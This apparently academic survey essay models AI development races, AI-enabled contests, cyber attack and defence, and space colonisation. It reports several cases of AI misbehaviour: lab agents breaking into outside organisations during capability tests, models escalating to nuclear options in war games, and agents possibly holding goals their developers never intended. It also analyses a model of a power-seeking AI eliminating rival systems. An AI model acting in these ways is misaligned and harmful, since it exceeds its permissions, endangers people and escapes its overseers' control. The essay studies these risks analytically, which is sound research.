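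Faster news can keep firms from stopping together. If the average lag falls from 2 units to 1.25, the lower threshold rises to 11 percent and the upper one falls to 13 percent. Firms whose trust is at 10 percent could stop together with the slower news, but with the faster news each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

These thresholds are low because disaster is almost certain in the example unless both firms stop. They also depend on the assumption that danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider the alternative, in which a technology that already exists remains dangerous. A firm that stops then escapes only the further increase in risk, so it stops when

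a ≤ (rate at which λ is rising)/(r + λ)

where r is the discount rate. With the earlier values and r = 0.1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4. Two rivals with a = 0.8 would therefore never stop, however high the risk became. Whether danger slows the race depends on whether stopping removes it.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the harm from racing in months. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab knows more about how to control its systems when it reaches each level of capability.

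The labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of what they stand to gain. Their chances of winning it follow the difference form, with arrival dates in place of efforts. With the weight Gan gives to a lead, being one year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Suppose three labs are tied and one considers delaying by a month. Because later gains are worth less, the delay reduces its expected return by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points from 33.3 percent, a 5 percent drop. Since the prize is half of what the lab stands to gain, this reduces its expected return by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The delay reduces only the lab's own third of the hazard, so the lab will accept it only if a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

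A common rule delays all labs together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in hazard counts as a benefit. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by 0.25 points, one thirty-third of the reduction needed without the rule.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
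| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that labs in the model choose that share. The comparison of 18 months with 69 therefore shows what the model implies if labs race this fast for the reasons in the model, but it doesn't estimate how much slower real labs would go under a common rule.

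If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points compared with 69 in the main case. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, down from 65 percent, and the rest comes from each lab ignoring the harm to others. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, the model cannot reproduce the assumed research share, however strong the contest is.

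The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold in total, while labs use almost none of it for capability research. Investors might not pay for that growth if the new machines could only run barely improving models for customers, and slower growth would change the length of the takeoff again.

In the model, a race can destroy most of a prize's value without any wasteful spending. After allowing for risk and delay, the labs' combined stake is worth 24 percent of its face value if they race and 79 percent under the common rule.

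Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect competitors to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one lab leads the others to slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what every lab keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

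In this model, full openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard its research added. But real labs publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the labs publish.

### A dilemma or a failure of trust?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that danger does not deter racing. A developer that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same disaster whether or not it deploys its own, so the harm does not affect its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers deploy despite a negative expected return, and finds that this region grows as the disaster becomes worse.

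The same cancellation occurs in the opening example if a second developer that rushes adds no further risk. Rushing against a rival that rushes then yields 40 − 0.2C, while being careful yields −0.2C, so rushing is better by 40 whatever the value of C.

But racing is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does, because being careful is still the best reply to a careful rival when C exceeds 150. If each developer's haste does add risk, as in the original table, C no longer cancels, and when C exceeds 200 it is better to be careful even against a rival that rushes. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on the rival continuing regardless and on one's own haste adding little risk. Tan defends the first assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts.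 In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, greater danger makes firms stop sooner. If λ starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the earlier example, the upper limit falls from 3.5 units to 1.7, and the chance of disaster by then falls from 78 to 63 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the opposite of Tan's because, in their model, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too.

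A later model by the same two economists, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), contains all three possibilities from the opening table. Firms can slow down, pause and resume, and disaster is possible only when the leading system gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. When the hazard is low, firms that start tied at that level cannot stay at it as it rises in any of the equilibria the paper focuses on. At intermediate hazards, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, and at high hazards racing is no longer an equilibrium.

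Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A lab may have a far better system in house than the one it has released, so it can build up a lead before its rivals find out. As in repeated games, slow detection makes cheating more attractive, and here the delay is the time between building a system and revealing it. With the paper's illustrative values for profits and discounting, and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever systems are ahead of safety, labs can sustain restraint if they release their systems within 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, they must release them within 0.09 units, because cheating is less dangerous.

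Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be in the interest of each of two states. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control would be large enough compared with the benefit of a safe victory, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the harm would be smaller, each prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If it would be smaller still, both race, especially when they are almost level. In another case, the leader would rather pause, but the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

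A moratorium becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither state can be sure how much capability superintelligence requires. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited now but improving, and cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people see the danger as greater than before. The letters and polls show concern among researchers and the public, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would give up, and the model depends on how governments judge that loss.

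Other writers dispute that racing serves a state's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate the gains from winning and that racing by one side makes its opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the opposing view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

Statements by the heads of the labs offer some evidence of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a failure of trust. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer implies a failure of trust, because in a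 prisoner's dilemma he would want to race even if everyone else had stopped. But the answer didn't commit him to anything, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to believe that he would pause if they did.

### The money going into AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is 77 percent more than in 2025 and equals a quarter of that year's world military spending. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Some of this money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

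A contest model predicts that spending will rise when the prize grows, but firms would also spend more if they expected more customers. The dissipation ratio can't be calculated because nobody knows what the prize is worth.

Total spending on AI would overstate the waste from the race. A data centre built to beat a rival can also answer customers' questions, and Gan's baseline assigns 45 percent of computing power to customers. Research can also be useful, even to people who never pay the lab that did it. When a chipmaker charges far more than its chips cost to make, the difference is only a transfer to its shareholders.

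Competing labs waste resources by duplicating work and by rushing. Suppose two labs each spend 50 to develop nearly the same system, which is worth 150 to its users. The net gain is 50, although a dissipation ratio would count all 100 the labs spent as lost. One lab alone could have created a gain of 100, so the rivalry wastes at most 50. It wastes less if competition lowers prices or leads the labs to try different ideas. Labs may also buy chips sooner and at higher prices than they would without a rival. These losses don't include the shared hazard, which would not appear in any lab's accounts.

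### The pauses and the accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

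OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters said it had also dropped a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

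These decisions count against the idea that a lab always does best to race, because neither company waited for a binding agreement. They are also some evidence against Tan's prediction that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the pauses may reflect private costs more than the shared hazard. Tan's model allows for this, since one of its remedies is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. The August pauses also lasted only weeks, whereas racing and the common rule differ by 51 months in Gan's calculation.

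Also in September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could protect established firms from competition. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such appeals can be both sincere and self-interested, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to cut corners on safety.

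On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and has no provision on how fast the labs should develop AI. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

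Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would not fall further because the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The accord is too recent to test these predictions.

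The auditors could still help if they learned what each lab had built but not yet released, which would shorten the delay that makes restraint fragile in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the results, so a lab's rivals may learn nothing from its audit. The labs also have not agreed on a pace for the auditors to check.

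## What changes when rivals use AI to compete?

Litigants, lobbyists, hackers and armies can all use AI to compete for prizes unrelated to building it. The formulas for contests, guns and butter, and arms races show whether waste would rise or fall if AI changed one quantity at a time. There is much less evidence on whether AI changes those quantities.

Every result in the table is calculated from those formulas. Unless a row gives other values, two equal rivals compete with V = 100 and m = 1.

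| Quantity | Change | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost of effort, both rivals | 1 to 0.1 | Total spending stays at 50 |
| Unit cost of effort, one rival | 1 to 0.1 | Total spending falls from 50 to 16.5 |
| Decisiveness, m | 0.5 to 1 | Total spending rises from 25 to 50 |
| Number of rivals, n | 2 to 10 | Total spending rises from 50 to 90 |
| Secure share, s | 95% to 90% | Arms take 5% of resources instead of 2.5% |
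| Reaction, k, with a fatigue of 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | A stable arms race runs away |

### Cheaper effort

If AI cuts the cost of effort to a tenth for both rivals, each buys 250 units of effort instead of 25, but still spends 25 and wins half the time. If only one rival has AI, it wins ten times in eleven. Each then spends only 8.3, because the rival without AI has little chance of winning and the one with AI has little need to spend more.

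With three rivals, some may drop out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the condition for this in Tullock's contest with m = 1. If all three value the prize equally, a rival stays out when its unit cost is higher than the other two rivals' unit costs combined. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for the remaining rivals' effort. The next table applies these results to three rivals competing for a prize of 100, where AI cuts a rival's unit cost from 1 to 0.1.

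| Rivals with AI | Rivals that compete | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 66.7 |

In this example, spending falls steeply when the first rival adopts AI, then almost quadruples as the others follow, returning to its original level. AI therefore has no lasting effect on spending, apart from whatever the rivals paid to adopt it. A researcher who studied only some of the adoptions could conclude that AI reduces waste or that it greatly increases it, depending on which ones the study covered.

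In other models, equal gains from AI can leave rivals worse off. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, studies research assistants who compete for a fixed number of places on doctoral programmes. When AI makes all of them more productive, more of them can show strong work, so strong work is less likely to win a place, and the assistants may end up worse off even though they produce more.

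The figures Wang cites on competition for journal space predate generative AI, so they cannot show how much AI would worsen it. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, yearly submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled, while the number of papers they published fell. Acceptance rates dropped from about 15 to 6 percent, and the average paper nearly tripled in length, so authors were doing far more work for fewer places.

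### Decisiveness, entry and security

AI could raise or lower decisiveness (m). In one of the derivations that Jia and colleagues review, m is higher when luck matters less, so a tool that made people's performance more consistent would raise m and, with it, total spending. But Wang argues that AI lets an assistant produce polished routine work with little thought, which makes such work a weaker sign of ability. Supervisors then give more weight to original contributions that AI cannot automate. On that account, m would fall for routine work and might rise for original work. The net effect is unknown without measurements of m before and after people adopt AI.

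The number of capable rivals, n, probably depends on who can get the technology. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) claims that free models and commercial AI services have put AI-assisted hacking within reach of every kind of attacker, and that its cost has fallen dramatically. The paper gives no figures for either claim. If the claims are right, n rises and so does waste. If only a few rivals have the best systems, n may fall instead, as in the table for three rivals, where the third drops out once the other two have AI.

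The secure share of output, s, matters most for states and firms that are now fairly safe. In the simplest guns-versus-butter model, two equal rivals each put (1 − s)/2 of their resources into arms. A small fall in s, from 95 to 90 percent, doubles the share of output that others can seize and therefore doubles spending on arms. Computer networks are a natural place to ask whether AI makes property harder to protect.

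### An attacker that wears down the defence

Bono models a company that defends a network and an attacker that tries to break in. Both can buy AI to add to their ordinary methods, which alone would produce a break-in with probability q₀. If the defender buys h units of AI and the attacker buys z, the probability becomes

q = q₀A / (q₀A + (1 − q₀)(1 + Eh))

Here A is the potency of the attack, which starts at 1 and rises with z, and E is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI, which falls as z rises. This is a form of Tullock's contest, except that the attacker's spending both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. For example, if a defender is good at detecting intruders, attackers invest in evading detection, and if it is good at sorting alarms, they flood it with false ones.

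As an illustration, suppose that q₀ is 50 percent, A = √(1 + z) and E = 1/(1 + z). If the defender buys 4 units and the attacker none, the chance of a break-in falls to 17 percent. If the attacker then buys 3 units, the attack becomes twice as potent, which alone would raise the chance to 29 percent. But the 3 units also make the defender's AI a quarter as effective, so its 4 units have the effect of one, and the chance returns to 50 percent.

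To compare the two sides, Bono divides the extra risk from one more unit of attack by the reduction in risk from one more unit of defence. This arms race ratio is

A′(1 + Eh)/(AE) + |E′|h/E

where A′ and E′ are the rates at which A and E change as z grows. The first term is the attacker's gain from a stronger attack, and the second is its gain from eroding the defence. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 before either side buys AI, so a unit of defence does twice as much as a unit of attack. Once the defender has bought 4 units, the ratio is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. The defender's own spending has given the attacker something to erode.

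A ratio above 1 does not mean the attacker is winning. The ratio would have risen to 2.5 even without erosion, because each further unit of defence removes less risk than the last. It also leaves out what AI costs and what a break-in is worth, which both help determine the equilibrium. The next table gives the Nash equilibrium for the same functions when a break-in costs the defender 100 and earns the attacker 100.

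| | Unit cost of 1: chance of break-in | Unit cost of 1: total spending | Unit cost of 0.1: chance of break-in | Unit cost of 0.1: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack does not erode defence | 16% | 18.3 | 8% | 10.5 |
| Attack erodes defence | 74% | 18.2 | 87% | 11.0 |

Erosion hardly changes total spending here, but it makes a break-in more than four times as likely at a unit cost of 1. Cheaper AI helps the defender unless there is erosion, in which case it helps the attacker. Unlike in Tullock's contest, cheaper AI also lowers total spending, because each side's ordinary methods keep their effect however much AI the two sides buy. The figures would differ with other functions, perhaps by a lot.

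The race in this model cannot escalate without limit, as Richardson's can, because neither side will spend more than a break-in is worth to it. Bono shows that if there is only one equilibrium, the two sides reach it from any starting point. But the proof that there is only one has a gap, because it lets the attacker anticipate the defender's response, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's choice as given. The example in the table does have a single equilibrium.

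Bono's main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect. If a security team divides its attention equally among ten entry points, and an alarm at one doesn't help at the others, the starting ratio rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. If an alarm helps as much at the other entry points as at its own, the ratio stays at 0.5. If it helps half as much at the others, the ratio is about 0.9. Bono concludes that sharing information can matter more than buying better AI.

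This result follows closely from the assumptions, because the model divides the team's attention by ten and full sharing multiplies it by ten, which restores it. Even with full sharing, an attacker can try all ten entry points. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent.

Bono argues that two kinds of waste appear together when there are many companies. Each company spends too much on its own protection, because part of the benefit comes from diverting attackers to others. Each also shares too few warnings, because other companies receive most of the benefit. The argument is plausible, but Bono does not derive it from a model with several defenders and has no data on how fast attacks erode defences.

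### Rent-seeking by manipulation

Rent-seekers can also use AI to mislead the people they want something from, by inventing expert reports or flooding a market with rumours. Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, describes such a market by its transparency, T, which runs from 0 to 1. In each period AI adds γ to transparency by making information easier to find and check. Rivals' average effort at manipulation, x, takes some away:

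next period's T = T + γ − δx

Here δ is the damage that a unit of manipulation does. Transparency stays constant when x = γ/δ. This point appears unstable under the paper's own formulas, although Zhang treats it as the point where the market settles. In those formulas, manipulation is more profitable in an opaque market, so a fall in transparency attracts more manipulation, which lowers transparency further.

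Suppose each rival's best effort is x = 1 − T, where T is transparency, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Transparency then stays constant at T = 0.8, where x = 0.2. This balance is a tipping point between an honest market and a dishonest one. If transparency starts at 0.7, rivals choose an effort of 0.3, and transparency falls to 0.65 and keeps falling. If it starts at 0.9, it rises to 0.95 and then to 1.

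AI can raise or lower this tipping point. If it doubles γ, the tipping point falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and a market that starts at 0.7 recovers. If it doubles δ, the tipping point rises to 0.9. A tax that reduces everyone's effort by 0.15 would lower the tipping point from 0.8 to 0.65. These calculations leave out the extra profit from new kinds of manipulation, which Zhang's model includes and which would raise the tipping point.

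The paper also simulates a social media platform on which agents spread false content for gain. Their effort starts near its maximum and falls almost to zero within 20 steps, while transparency rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1. But the simulated platform detects and punishes false content, so the result shows what strong enforcement can do if it works, and is little evidence about the effect of AI. Zhang acknowledges that there are no large datasets to calibrate the model. The model also has no fixed prize, so it cannot be used to calculate a dissipation ratio.

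### Faster reactions

In Richardson's equations, speeding up every rate equally does not change the arms levels at which a race settles. If AI makes every rate in the example with k = l = 1 ten times as fast, the two states still settle at 3 units each, but ten times sooner. The longest lag at which the race stays stable also shrinks tenfold, from about half a year to 19 days, so stability is unaffected if AI shortens the actual lag tenfold too.

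AI is more dangerous if it speeds up a state's response to its rivals but not its response to the cost of arming. It might help a ministry spot a rival's new weapons and order its own within days, while parliament still takes a year to notice the cost. In the equations, the reaction coefficient would then rise while the fatigue coefficient stayed the same, which can turn a stable race into a runaway one. No study has estimated either coefficient for states that use AI this way.

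AI could also make disarmament agreements easier to keep by improving monitoring, as long as it did not help cheats hide just as much. Rivals who detect cheating sooner can sustain an agreement with a lower discount factor, meaning they can place less value on future payoffs and still have reason to comply.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put speed at the centre of a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They ask whether the first AI system that seeks power for itself would eliminate all later ones or have to coexist with them. In the simplest version of their model, the leader starts planning an attack as soon as it is able, and the second system starts on its defence some time later. The attack succeeds if

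attack time < lag + defence time

The time both systems need to become capable cancels out. In one of the paper's examples, an attack takes 30 units of time on average, a defence takes 3, and the defending system becomes capable 15 units after the attacking one. The defence is therefore ready after 18 units, and the paper estimates that the attack has a 0.3 percent chance of success, allowing for uncertainty about all three times.

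Now suppose that better AI makes both attack and defence ten times as fast but leaves the lag at 15. The attack takes 3 units and the defence is ready only after 15.3, so the attack succeeds. Speeding both up equally favours the leader because the head start stays the same length. If the lag also fell tenfold, to 1.5, the defence would again be ready in time.

More rivals make a complete victory harder. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and these chances are independent, it defeats all five only about a third of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a system unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend than to attack. In contest models, more rivals also mean more total spending, so a crowded field may prevent domination but increase the resources spent on competing.

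The model includes neither a prize nor a cost of effort, so it cannot measure waste. It also treats success as certain once the inequality holds, gives every system the same attack and defence times, and allows only one encounter. The paper leaves out bargaining, arguing that a leader that accepted a concession would still gain by attacking afterwards. More systems might survive if they could enforce a deal or expected to profit from trade.

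### Do AI agents play like the models' rivals?

The models assume that rivals calculate their best responses, but people in laboratory contests typically spend much more than the equilibrium amount. Delegating to AI agents could reduce waste if the agents spent closer to that amount.

There is no direct evidence on how AI changes spending in contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and none covered Tullock's contest or the all-pay auction. Teo suggests that models play well-known games close to equilibrium because they reproduce textbook solutions from their training data. If so, they would not spend more than the equilibrium amount in a standard contest, as people do. But one of the reviewed studies does not fit this explanation. It found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in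 a prisoner's dilemma played once, compared with 37 percent for people, although cooperation is never the equilibrium choice in that game.

Auctions are the closest well-studied case, although usually only the winner pays. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. One model, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly at equilibrium when each bidder knew its own value for the item. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid too much, whereas most of the models that departed from the theory bid too little.

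Results from other games are mixed. In *Not Yet* (2026), people did better than language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides its troops among several battlefields. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) simulated a market in which buyers and sellers call out prices, and found that models didn't get as close to the equilibrium as people do.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), AI agents ran firms that chose how much to invest and produce. In the experiments where four dominant firms together held 95 percent of the market, those firms produced less than the equilibrium amount, which kept prices 12 to 32 percent above the equilibrium level on average. Such restraint harms customers in a market, but it would reduce waste in a contest for a fixed prize. The agents did not hold back on investment, however, which was close to equilibrium.

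The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) is closer to an arms race. In each round, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The agents were given the ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of each version, for 320 in all.

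| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Chupilkin reads the second row as support for the view that a world of several powers is less stable than a world of two. Part of the rise occurs simply because there is a third agent that might attack. If agents attacked independently at the rate implied by the first row, adding a third would raise the share of games with an attack from 65 to 79 percent. But they were not fully independent, since both agents attacked together in about half of the two-agent wars, twice as often as expected by chance. Some models were also much more aggressive than others. The extra agent alone therefore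 probably accounts for less than the full 14 points, but the experiment cannot show how much of the rest of the rise comes from fear of the others.

The third row fits theory only roughly. If both agents know which round is last, each should attack in that round, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Every game ended in an attack, but often after some peaceful rounds. The fourth row is encouraging because the messages were not binding, so an agent could promise peace and attack anyway.

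No agent could retaliate after an attack or choose how heavily to arm, so the experiment measures neither deterrence nor waste. Chupilkin warns that the results depend on training and prompts and do not carry over directly to states.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts an earlier war game that gave models more options. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of nations. All five escalated early in the game. Peaceful actions remained more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

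Nobody knows exactly what such agents are trying to achieve. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite studies in which language models make choices consistent with maximising an expected return, but also work that questions whether their preferences are stable. Developers train an agent towards a goal but cannot confirm that it has learned it. In a contest model, the value an agent puts on the prize may therefore differ from its owner's V. An agent that had learned to care about winning for its own sake would overspend, as some people seem to in laboratory contests.

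### Would AI make promises easier to keep?

Rivals waste resources on arms largely because they cannot trust each other's promises. Software might help, because one program can read another's code. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once if each player's program can see the other's code.

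The same idea applies to the choice between guns and butter. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of resources and let a program decide how much to put into arms. The program puts in nothing if the other rival's program is identical to it, and 50 otherwise. If both rivals use this program, both disarm and keep 100. A rival that switches to a different program faces an armed opponent and can get no more than 50, so neither gains by switching, even if they never meet again.

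*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports that nobody has yet found a practical use for this kind of mutual transparency. A modern AI agent consists of billions of numbers whose effects its developers cannot fully explain, so a rival that read them would learn little. The rival would also have to know that the code it read was the code in use, and that the owner had no weapons outside the program's control.

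*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* is more pessimistic. It argues that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. On this view, AI creates a new verification problem before it helps with any existing ones. If two states signed a treaty and then relied on AI for military decisions, neither could check that the other's system would comply.

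Firmer commitments can also increase conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that a device that can bind its owner to a promise can also bind its owner to a threat. Ransomware, for instance, becomes more profitable if victims can be sure that payment will restore their files. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a race to the bottom in which each side tries to design a tougher bargaining agent than the other's. If two owners are dividing 100 and each irrevocably instructs its agent to refuse anything below 60, there is no deal and both get nothing, although each would have preferred 40 to nothing.

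A commitment may be believable only if no person can cancel it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if Soviet leaders were dead or cut off. The same automatic response that deters an attack would make a false alarm catastrophic. Leaving people in charge does not always prevent such errors. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

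## Could a race for space consume the resources it is meant to win?

Settlers in star systems 100 light years apart would learn of a broken promise a century late, and any punishment would take at least another century to arrive. The matter and energy outside the solar system could therefore become a prize that nobody owns and rivals can't divide by agreement. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) asks how settlers would behave in a race for these resources.

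### How the fastest settlers take over

In Hanson's model, space is almost empty apart from scattered oases such as stars. A probe lands at an oasis and uses its resources to build a colony, which then launches more probes. Hanson assumes that the first probe to land gets the oasis, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty system against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies act independently and want different things, and that expansion continues for many generations before it meets settlers from elsewhere.

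Over that time, selection determines who is at the frontier. Colonies that stop to enjoy their resources fall behind, and the descendants of those that hurry on reach the next empty systems first. Eventually the frontier moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain.

Suppose a colony can build 1,000 probes in 50 years and one probe in 500 survives the flight, so that on average two found new colonies. If the colony's output doubles every five years, it could instead launch 500 probes after 45 years and still expect one to survive. Its descendants would then gain five years on their rivals in every generation. Colonies can keep launching earlier with fewer probes until each expects only one to survive and found another colony, which is what Hanson finds at a stable frontier.

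This resembles a contest with free entry, in which rivals keep joining until nobody expects a profit. But the colonists give up population growth, and a thousand lost probes could be a large or negligible share of a star system's resources.

Competition can also make each probe very expensive. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survives a flight, a probe that suffers half the losses per light year survives the same flight one time in a million. Colonists would therefore pay up to a million times as much for it.

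The premises are demanding, and Hanson does not claim they are likely to hold everywhere. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later essay on life a million years from now, Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that the essay's assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, colonists leave a system when growth there starts to slow, so they never begin projects with slow returns, such as collecting most of a star's light. The few who stay behind hurry after the others because they have inherited the same preference for speed.

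Hanson proposed the model to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that nothing was intercepting even 1 percent of any star's light. On Hanson's account, colonists could have passed through long ago and left that light unused. But he accepts that the lack of signs needs no such explanation if expanding civilisations are extremely rare, so it is weak evidence for the model.

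Despite the paper's title, the model allows vast resources to remain unused behind the frontier, and Hanson gives no figure for the share burned. A colony spends nearly everything it has accumulated on its next launch, but after a few decades that might be most of a planet or only a few small asteroids. Slower settlers might also arrive later and use what the first wave left. Hanson doesn't model this possibility, but he notes that a second wave travelling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume.

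### The energy cost of speed

The share burned depends partly on how much energy it takes to go faster. A payload of mass M travelling at speed v has kinetic energy

(γ − 1)Mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light and Mc² is the payload's rest-mass energy, the energy it would release if all its matter were converted to energy. The second column of the table gives the energy needed to launch the payload alone, ignoring losses in propulsion. The third adds the energy needed to launch the fuel for stopping, assuming the payload brakes with an ideal rocket whose exhaust is pure light.

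| Speed as a share of light speed | Launch energy without braking, in units of Mc² | Launch energy with ideal braking, in units of Mc² | Years to travel 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 5.6 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 86 | 1,010 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 955 | 1,001 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 9,860 | 1,000.1 |

If the payload doesn't need to brake, raising its speed from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and gets it there nine years sooner. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent multiplies the energy by a little over three and saves less than a year.

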